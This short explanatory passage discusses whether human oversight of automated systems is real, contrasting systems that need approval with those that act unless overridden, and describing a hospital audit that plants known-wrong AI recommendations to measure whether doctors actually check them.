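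It also matters what a system does when nobody responds. Some systems act only after a person approves, while others act unless a person objects. If an officer has ten seconds to respond and spends them looking at another screen, a system that needs approval holds fire, while one that acts by default kills somebody. Both could have a button marked "override" and a log showing that a human was on duty. For a strike on a building, the system should wait for approval. A car about to hit a pedestrian can't wait, so its designers should admit that nobody will review the decision before the car acts, and concentrate on the rules and tests.

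A hospital can test whether its doctors are really checking the AI system's recommendations by occasionally inserting one that is known to be wrong and counting how often they reject it. A safeguard would stop these recommendations from reaching a patient. If the doctors approve 18 out of 20, the system is making the decisions, even though the doctors sign the forms.
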